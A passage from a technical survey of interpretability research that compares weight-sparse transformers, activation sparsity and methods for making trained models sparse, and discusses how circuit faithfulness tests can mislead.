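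The three-step description leaves out a layer 3 attention head that strengthens the nesting signal and a late MLP layer that helps turn the final signal into logits. Gao and colleagues removed both and scaled up two other values to compensate. To justify removing the layer 3 contribution, they replaced it with a multiple of the layer 2 signal plus a constant. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of it seems to repeat the layer 2 signal. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

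### Tracing a circuit without task examples

Gao and colleagues found all three circuits by starting from a task. They hope researchers will eventually be able to start from the weights instead, by picking a component and following its connections. This only works if the component doesn't have too many connections that belong to other behaviours, so they counted all the edges between each circuit's main components and the rest of the network.

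The third circuit in the comparison tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, a later head attends to the matching copy and retrieves the type.

| Circuit | Main components | Total edges | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
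| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Counting brackets, with the parts left out of the description | 65 | 1,500 | 23 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. A researcher could examine the other 32 one by one, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without task examples. They think doing so might be difficult for the variable circuit and would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity, so most circuits in these models are probably still too hard to understand without starting from a task.

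Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares these circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Each head in that circuit has 64 channels, and the circuit doesn't explain the MLPs, while Gao's group explains tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his group could train a new model to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 as it was. He also concedes that random neurons and connections in a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

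### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a randomly chosen weight has a simple description. They looked for the tokens on which setting each weight to zero changes the model's predictions, rather than starting from a task.

The researchers sampled weights from the MLP layers, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded how much the prediction changed at every position in a body of text. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote 100 short Python functions meant to identify those positions. One function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

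To score a function, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only where the function is true and measured the share of the damage that this repaired, which they call recovery. They then restored it only where the function is false, and call the repaired share the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the function is false reduces the increase to 0.0008, a recovery of 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8 (1 − 0.2), so the function passes the threshold of 0.75. A function must also be false on at least half of the text, because one that is always true would get a perfect score without describing anything. A function that is true at random on half of the positions would score about 0.5.

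Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the best function for each weight on new text, because a function might fit the text it came from by chance. Their strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably. They compared two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, with two dense models. All percentages refer to nonzero weights.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
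|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column of these results. A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The rates from the ten-sample test, about 10% and 15%, are safer to quote because much of the dense models' apparent success disappears under that test.

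Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of interpretable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The comparison between Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70m is harder to interpret because the first was trained on Python and the second on general text, and simple rules about tokens may be more common in code.

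Some of the gap could be due to noise, because single weights in dense models usually have small effects, which are harder to measure reliably. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Among weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter in the sparse models passed the ten-sample test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

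These rates could underestimate how many weights have a simple description. The functions mostly use one token or its neighbours, so they can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back. However, a function that predicts when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

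The study also concludes that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, because a zero weight is trivial to explain. Since 98–99% of the weights are zero, this would be true even if nobody could interpret any of the nonzero weights. Only the rates for nonzero weights matter to someone who wants to understand the model's computation.

Sparse training still leaves some weak connections. In all four models, the effects of nonzero weights ranged over about four orders of magnitude. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. Of the 20 strongest, some raise its activity on words such as "whispered", and others lower it on similar verbs such as "believed". The other 66 had effects too small to measure. Gao's claim that sparse weights rule out interference is therefore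 true of connections whose weights are zero, but some of the nonzero weights could still be useless or harmful.

### Sparse activations as an alternative

Another way to make a model more readable is to limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model of this kind on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations pass on their values at each token.

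To measure how interpretable the neurons are, they had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to predict whether other passages activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers, so width alone doesn't account for most of the improvement.

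Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Fourteen of 15 other prompts needed no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

These circuits look about as small as those in weight-sparse models, but each one explains a single prediction, while Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work on every prompt in a task. There are also few neurons to choose from, since only eight are active in each of five layers and so only 40 can contribute at any token. The connections are still dense, with about 67 million virtual weights between two successive MLP layers, so a researcher who wanted to know what a neuron does on all inputs would face the same problem as Turner and colleagues.

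Activation sparsity appears to be much less costly. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss of 35 models with the formula

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. The models are tiny, so this may not hold at larger sizes. Very wide layers also waste neurons. The share of dead neurons was 3.5% in the main model but 22.9% when the layers were twice as wide.

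### The cost of weight sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this to the hardware, since graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, not blocks with scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose units that can skip zeros do about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros therefore can't save time until about 94% of the weights are zero. In practice, Gao and colleagues saw an advantage when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

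Training sparse models also takes more computation than training dense ones. The program has to calculate the update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to know which will be largest afterwards. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as in a dense model of the same width, and the sparse model has to be much wider to predict equally well. Better software could reduce the computation, but Gao and colleagues think even specialised chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes up space on the chip. Many neurons also die during training despite the four-weight minimum, which wastes part of the computation.

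The finished models aren't fully readable either. On harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but that a small amount of superposition may always be useful to a model.

A node's exact value can matter as well as whether it is active. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a switch between two values and measured how well the circuit still did its task. The circuits often still worked, and wider models tended to do better. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, but it makes circuits larger. The model with the smallest circuits therefore doesn't necessarily have the simplest nodes, which is a reason not to judge readability by edge counts alone.

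The largest doubt is whether the method scales. Gao and colleagues trained their models only on Python and studied tasks that a person can solve in a moment. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in a more capable model would involve enormous circuits, perhaps too large to interpret without automated help, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

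The researchers don't expect anyone to train a frontier model with most weights exactly zero. They want to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that also appear in dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the compute needed by either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

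## Adding exact sparsity to an already trained model

A sparse model trained from scratch can't directly show how an existing dense model works. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to add exact sparsity to an already trained model. Their methods differ in what they make sparse: a second model that runs alongside the first, the connections between learned features, the links between positions in attention, or the weight matrices.

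All these methods produce a sparse model that researchers study in place of the original. The sparse model may compute the same outputs in a different way, so a circuit found in it may not exist in the original.

### Training a sparse model beside a dense one

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model and a set of bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Each attention layer and each MLP layer has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder sets all but the largest entries of its output to zero. A bridge is therefore much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own channels.

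Let h_d and h_s be the dense and sparse models' activations at one bridge, f its encoder and g its decoder. Let D and S stand for running the rest of the dense or sparse model from that point, and let y be the dense model's normal predictions. The training loss includes three terms for each bridge:

NMSE(f(h_d), h_s) + NMSE(g(h_s), h_d)

KL(y, S(f(h_d)))

KL(y, D(g(h_s)))

NMSE is a normalised squared error, so the first line penalises bad translation in either direction. Each of the other two lines uses a hybrid of the two models. One hybrid starts in the dense model, crosses the bridge and finishes in the sparse model, and the other goes the opposite way. The fourth part of the loss is the sparse model's ordinary next-token prediction error.

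The hybrids make it harder for the sparse model to get the right answers through a different computation from the dense model's. Suppose the dense model computes in layer 1 whether a string began with a single or a double quote, and the sparse model doesn't do so until layer 3. In a hybrid that switches from sparse to dense after layer 2, the dense layers wouldn't receive the quote type, so the hybrid would probably predict badly and raise the loss.

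Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers in total, which gives 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on the mixtures that switch once between sparse and dense layers, of which there are fewer than 20.

Even perfect bridges would only show that the two models agree between layers. Within a layer, the dense model might combine hundreds of neurons to produce a value that the sparse model computes with two.

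### Steering the dense model through a bridge

To test whether the bridges are useful, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 on a prompt with a double quote and −2 on the same prompt with a single quote. Multiplying the difference, −5, by the bridge's weights for that channel and correcting for the typical size of activations in each model gives a vector to add to the dense model's activations. A steering strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of the vector to add.

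They ran two tests on a four-layer dense model, using a different sparse model for each. In one test, they chose a channel in the sparse model, just before its last attention layer, that tracks the quote type. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and steered the model towards a single quote. The probability that it would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

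In the other test, "while True" should be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. A channel before the last MLP layer was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Steering a "return True" prompt towards "while True" made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These results suggest that the bridges find directions that the dense model uses. But each test involved only one hand-picked channel, and neither tested a connection. The dense model could represent the quote type along the right direction without computing it from the same neurons or copying it with the same head as the sparse model. To test a connection, a researcher could steer the node at one end and check whether the dense model's state changes as expected at the other.

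Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. They suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Switching off connections between features

Researchers who already use cross-layer transcoders can add sparsity to the connections between features. A sparsely connected transcoder gives each virtual weight a learned switch. If f_u lists the activations of earlier features and V_u their virtual weights to the features of a later layer, the later features have activations

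σ(Σ (M_u ⊙ V_u) f_u)

where the sum runs over all earlier layers, σ is the transcoder's activation function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. M_u is a mask of zeros and ones that stays the same on every prompt. Two features are therefore either connected or not, and nobody has to choose a threshold when drawing the graph.

Training uses a surrogate gradient for the switches, as Gao's group does for its pruning masks, and runs the transcoders in two modes. Each transcoder reads the model's real activations in the ordinary mode and only what its connected features supply in the sparse mode. The loss penalises the number of connections and the reconstruction errors in both modes, and includes a term that is meant to keep the sparse connections faithful to the original model. Without the ordinary mode, the sparse features could learn to reproduce the model's activations by a mechanism that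 the model doesn't use.

The method's developer has tried it on the six-layer model Pythia-70m. Reconstruction was better when features had more connections. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature, many features were easy to describe. One responded to capitalised words after "of" and another to function definitions, but at least one had no discernible pattern.

The feature for words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, which is still a lot to read. The developer doubted that these graphs gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders, but had not compared them. The graphs might be clearly better only with fewer than 20 connections per feature.

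Errors also build up from layer to layer. The sparse mode has no error nodes, so each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. If each of six layers passed on 90% of the information it received, only 53% would reach the end. In the experiment, reconstruction remained worse than with standard transcoders even when every connection was switched on.

Many features died during training, which made reconstruction even worse. More died in the sparse mode than in the ordinary mode. Standard transcoders lost about as many as the ordinary mode, so the switches can't be the only cause.

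The method leaves two important parts of the computation dense or unexplained. Every feature still receives an unmasked direct contribution from the token embeddings. The attention patterns and normalisation scales come from the original model, as they do in an ordinary attribution graph.

The switches also can't fix a poor choice of features. If a later feature depends on whether the text mentions an animal, but the transcoder has separate features for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", the later feature needs a connection to each. This problem led Turner and colleagues to look for a better basis instead of a better pruning score.

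The number of switches is also a practical obstacle, because every pair of features needs one. One proposal is to train without a mask, then give each feature about 1,000 candidate connections, chosen by which features are often active together. For a transcoder with 10 million features, this would reduce the number of switches from 100 trillion to about 10 billion.

### Shrinking connections instead of removing them

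*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on the input to an MLP and another on its output. Each autoencoder keeps only the k most active features at each token. The method then measures how much each output feature would change if an input feature changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.

At most k² entries of the Jacobian (1,024 for k = 32) can be nonzero at any token, because only k features are active on each side. The training loss adds the average absolute value of these entries to the usual reconstruction error, which pushes most of them towards zero.

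But they don't usually reach zero. In the earlier example of a unit with a thousand weak inputs of 0.01, shrinking each to 0.001 would reduce their largest possible total from 10 to 1. This is an improvement, but anyone drawing the circuit would still need a threshold, and the remaining total of 1 could matter.

The strong connections can also differ from one token to the next, whereas the switches in a sparsely connected transcoder are the same for every token. This may suit the model better, since an MLP can use the same feature differently in different contexts. But a short list of connections at one token doesn't give a short list for the whole model.

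### Making attention sparse

Researchers can fine-tune the model itself instead of building a separate set of features. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model to make its attention sparse. They count links between token positions within each head, whereas the edges in earlier sections connect components.

Normally, a head gives every earlier position some attention, even if the amount is tiny. A penalty on these amounts would make them smaller without making them zero. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to every link. For a query q_i at position i and a key k_j at position j, the gate A_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise. The head's output at position i is

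Σ A_ij p_ij v_j

where p_ij is the ordinary amount of attention and v_j is the value at position j. If a head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three positions and only the first gate is open, it copies 0.7 of the first value and nothing from the others.

Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a target τ. The quantity to minimise is

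Σ E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)

where E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l and CE is the prediction loss. Training also adjusts λ. When the loss rises above the target, λ increases and prediction takes priority, and when the loss falls below the target, λ decreases and more gates close. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

| Model | Original loss | Loss after training | Links still active |
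|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original pretraining loss, which is nearly true. OLMo's loss rose enough that it assigns the right token about 5% less probability on average, but its scores on several benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. Training took about 14 days for each model, on one H100 chip for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

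Very few attention links remain. GPT-2's training passages had 64 tokens, so each head has 2,080 possible links, counting each position's link to itself. If the percentage refers to these links, an average head has only four or five active, so most heads copy nothing to most positions. OLMo's passages were also fairly short, at 512 tokens, and Draye and colleagues say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention require further study.

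They then looked for the smallest circuits that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. On one prompt where GPT-2 has to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links, because training removed most of the links directly.

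These figures come from ranking heads and links separately for each prompt. When Draye and colleagues used one ranking for a whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to choose a later year. They suspect the sparse model uses different circuits for different versions of the same question. If so, sparsity made the model's behavior easier to explain on each prompt but harder to explain across the whole task.

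Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which often don't show why a head attended to a particular word. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and measured which heads carry each edge between features. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links on average. The analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed links contribute exactly zero and can be skipped.

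On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what made each one attend to "large". Features for both "opposite" and "large" contributed to the keys, while the queries came mainly from features that respond to bracketed text.

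The MLPs and all the weight matrices remain dense, so a researcher who wants to know how an MLP computes a feature still has to deal with its long tail of weak connections.

### Splitting weight matrices into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the weights sparse without training a new model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to minimise

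E‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is an input to the matrix on sample text, subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. The sample text matters because the product can't match W equally well for every input, so the method concentrates on inputs that the model actually receives.

For example, the output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs, 768 outputs and about 2.36 million weights. An exact factorisation into 768 dense units gives each unit 3,840 connections. If the number of nonzero entries in A and B together is half the number of weights in W, each unit has 1,536 connections on average, and if it is a quarter, each has 768. Both averages are still much larger than the handful of connections per neuron in Gao's sparsest models.

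Yan and colleagues replaced this matrix in layer 8 and compared circuits made of the resulting units with circuits made of transcoder features. They used the half-density version because its prediction loss was within 0.001 nats of the transcoders'. On all four tasks, its circuits needed substantially fewer connections to preserve the same share of the model's preference for the right answer. Fitting this version took 16,384 tokens, compared with about two million for the transcoders.

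The most striking count comes from the sparser, quarter-density version on the task of choosing a later year. With removed units set to zero, its circuit needed 12,303 connections to preserve the whole preference, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. However, the sparser version was less faithful to the original model, raising the loss by 0.0083 nats compared with only 0.0005 for the transcoder.

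Each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 features. The other circuit would contain about 16 units if they were of average size. The ratio of 15 therefore combines a factor of five from having fewer connections per unit and a factor of three from having fewer units. The factor of five is partly due to design, since nobody trained the transcoder to have sparse connections.

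To check that sparsity was responsible, Yan and colleagues also tested two exact factorisations of W with dense units. Both needed more connections than the sparse factors for the same task performance, but sometimes no more units. Sparse factors are therefore better at reducing the number of connections than the number of units.

The same pattern appeared in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, where the method needed 2,048 tokens and the transcoders needed between 67 and 134 million. But the researchers replaced only one matrix in that model. When they replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2 small, which is what transcoders normally do, the results were more mixed, and the transcoder did about as well as the method in several comparisons.

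A circuit within one matrix can also look good fairly easily, because the rest of the model still runs normally. In a version fitted without sample text, keeping only three of the 768 units preserved 96% of the preference on the docstring task. Those units may be very important, but other layers may account for most of the preference. Comparing the result with an empty circuit would show how much the three units add.

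A more demanding test is to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which lets errors accumulate. The loss after this replacement was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero entries without adding connections, which reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45.

They emphasise that their method used less than 1% as much text as sparse training, but this excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They also measured the from-scratch model partway through its schedule, when about 32% of its weights were nonzero. Gao's sparsest models keep about 0.1%, so the comparison provides little evidence about those models.

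The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. But on the docstring task and the task about Mary and John, removing the circuit reduced the factorised model's performance and hardly affected the model trained from scratch. Yan and colleagues included attention in the factorised model's circuits but allowed only MLP neurons in the other model's. This difference might explain the result, because attention heads do much of the computation for the Mary and John task in the original GPT-2.

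### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition also breaks up the model's weights, writing them as a sum of simple components and learning which components each input needs. Most inputs should use only a few components, but the connections within a component can be dense.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that VPD, a recent version of this method, gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The test replaced all four MLP layers of a small model at once. The paper warns that there is no straightforward way to compare the number of VPD components with the number of transcoder features.

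Yan and colleagues had less success with VPD. When they applied it to one matrix in GPT-2 small, the loss stayed too far from the original model's for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. They got better results when they trained VPD to match the matrix's output instead of the model's predictions. They have a competing method and tested only one matrix, so their results aren't strong evidence against VPD on whole models.

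### Same computation or same outputs

Similar predictions are weak evidence that two models work in the same way. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention. Both got the sums right, but the ordinary model spread information about each digit over many positions, while the sparse one looked up the digits it needed and then checked for a carry. Training for sparsity changed the algorithm as well as removing unused links.

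Fine-tuning an existing model could have the same result. The nine heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 explain that model well, but the original may use its 61 heads differently. Training compares only the two models' predictions, so the heads need not keep their original roles.

Checking that a sparse model matches the original's internal activations as well as its predictions is a stricter test, but matching the activations more closely doesn't always bring the predictions closer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) removed neurons from the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct what remained. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced its activations worse. Further corrections improved the activations without improving the predictions. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reproduce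 is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

That conclusion is reasonable for the text in the experiment. But matching activations matter more if a researcher cares about unusual inputs, because a difference in activations that doesn't affect the output on ordinary text might affect it on those inputs.

With sparse factors too, a closer match to the original weights doesn't guarantee better predictions. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the version fitted to sample text had a relative weight error of 0.415, compared with 0.366 for the version fitted to the weights alone, but it predicted text better. The version fitted to text is therefore most accurate on inputs like the sample text and could be much worse on others.

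The same matrix can also split into different units depending on the sample text, starting values or sparsity limits, and Yan and colleagues say that their circuits shouldn't be treated as unique. A single replacement matrix can do nearly the same job as the original even if its units aren't parts of the original model.

The best evidence comes from making a change based on the sparse version and checking its effect in the original. Besides the two bridge experiments, Yan and colleagues used the inputs of one unit to edit the original GPT-2 small. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit increased the preference for "down" over "left" by 0.216 and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. Using a random unit or a standard fine-tuning method produced a similar gain with larger side effects. But the researchers chose the direction of the edit's output themselves, so the test supports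 only the findings about the unit's inputs, not its output.

| Method | What becomes sparse | What stays dense | Largest test | Does it compute as the original does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Weights of a second model | The original model and the bridges | Four-layer model | Partly: activations match between layers, and two steering tests worked |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Connections between features | Connections from embeddings; attention is borrowed | Pythia-70m | Uncertain: training encourages it, but errors build up |
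| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Active features; their connections only shrink | Small connections between active features | MLP layers | Uncertain: they match each MLP's input and output, not its internal steps |
| Sparse attention | Links between token positions | MLPs and weight matrices | OLMo-7B | Unknown: training matches only the predictions |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Two factors of each weight matrix | Activations, embeddings and output map | All 48 matrices in GPT-2 small; one in Qwen3.5-27B | Approximately for one matrix on familiar text; less certain after fine-tuning |
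| Parameter decomposition | Components used on each input | Connections within a component | All MLPs in a four-layer model | Possibly: the components come from the original weights, but the choice of components is learned |

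## Testing whether an extracted circuit is faithful

A sparse model trained to imitate another can reach the same answers in a different way. So can a circuit that researchers cut out of the model they want to explain, because removing everything else changes the inputs that the remaining parts receive. The usual faithfulness test can't rule this out.

### Sufficiency, necessity and mechanism

Researchers make three different claims about circuits, and each needs its own test.

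| Claim | Main test | How a circuit can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the circuit alone produces the behaviour | Ablate everything outside the circuit | It may produce the behaviour in a way the full model doesn't |
| Necessity: the model fails without the circuit | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest | Its nodes may matter for a different reason from the one claimed |
| Mechanism: the circuit works as the model does | Change the prompt or an internal value, and compare the circuit's response with the model's | The two may differ on a change nobody tried |

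Normalised faithfulness measures sufficiency. To measure necessity, Arora and colleagues apply the same formula to the model with the circuit removed and call the result completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. In the min(1, a + b) example, a circuit containing only a is sufficient but not necessary, because b can produce the same output without it. The token embeddings are necessary for nearly everything a language model does but aren't sufficient for much.

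Passing both tests doesn't establish the mechanism either. In the earlier example of nodes Q and R, Q alone gives the right answer, and the model fails without Q. But a description that mentions only Q leaves out R, which cancels Q's whole contribution.

Some researchers use an easier version of the sufficiency test without noting the difference. They run the model on a corrupted prompt and insert the clean values of the circuit's nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets in information from outside the circuit. The full model computed those clean values using all its connections, so the value inserted for each head includes contributions from every head it depends on, even those outside the circuit.

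### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two tested circuits the same way. They then retested the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task. The original test replaced whole nodes with averages at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
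|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from corrupted prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The most worrying result came from ablating edges at specific positions, the method that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit. The median score was well over 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating nodes leaves every connection among the circuit's heads in place, while ablating edges also cuts the connections that the circuit doesn't include. Some of those cut connections presumably weaken the model's preference for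 the right name.

The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a very small logit difference. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the totals gives 4/4.5, or 89%, while the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, average 138%. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but do badly on many individual prompts.

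Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is simply correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They use one of the small transformers that run known programs, which calculates the proportion of x's seen so far. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so by that test the circuit doesn't need the edge. But the edge is necessary if its value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the positions.

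This also explains why ACDC had seemed to do poorly on these transformers when it used corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared it with the edges needed when activations are replaced with those from other prompts, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

In a more recent example, a demonstration of the *CircuitKIT* package, a circuit for refusing requests recovered 85% of the gap between refusing and complying under a mild form of patching. When a harsher ablation cut the circuit off from the surrounding computation, its output favoured complying. A score limited to between 0 and 1 would have recorded this reversal as zero.

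The same demonstration tested whether faithful circuits are a good guide to which parts of a model can be deleted permanently. It ranked the model's parts with ten methods and pruned the model by each ranking. Methods with higher faithfulness under patching tended to preserve less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). EAP-IG, despite its strong faithfulness, kept only 57% of the original accuracy, not much better than random deletion. This is a single experiment, but it is a good reason not to treat a faithfulness score as a general measure of importance.

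### When pruning finds a different mechanism

The tests above take a circuit as given. If an optimiser chooses the circuit, it can find one that passes the test without being faithful. In a February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models, Drori checked for this problem.

He trained sparse and dense models on short stories and used the mask-training algorithm to find circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a simplified version of the Mary and John task with "him" or "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

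The main result mostly held up. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, with nodes that seemed to detect the gender of a name or a question word.

Drori then changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No sensible model of English would continue the sentences this way. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task at a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very small, and a researcher who saw only that circuit could easily mistake it for a real mechanism.

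The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of this head's query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The head's average over the tokens therefore contained little except information about the name. But the circuit left out the step in which the full model finds the name.

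Other nodes changed their roles:

- A node that responds positively to male names in the full model responded negatively to female names in the circuit.
- A node that detected the gender of the first name in the circuit did not depend on the first name at all at the final token in the full model.
- A node that separated questions from statements in the circuit did not do so in the full model.

A necessity test may miss all of this. If removing such a node harms the full model, the node passes, even though it matters in that model for a different reason.

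### One hundred pruning runs

Drori's clearest test used the simplified Mary and John task, in which the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. He pruned only on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so two rules fit the prompts equally well: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
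|---|---|---|
| When Leo was at the store, Mia urged | him | him |
| When Mia was at the store, Leo urged | her | her |
| When Leo was at the store, Peter urged | him | her (wrong) |

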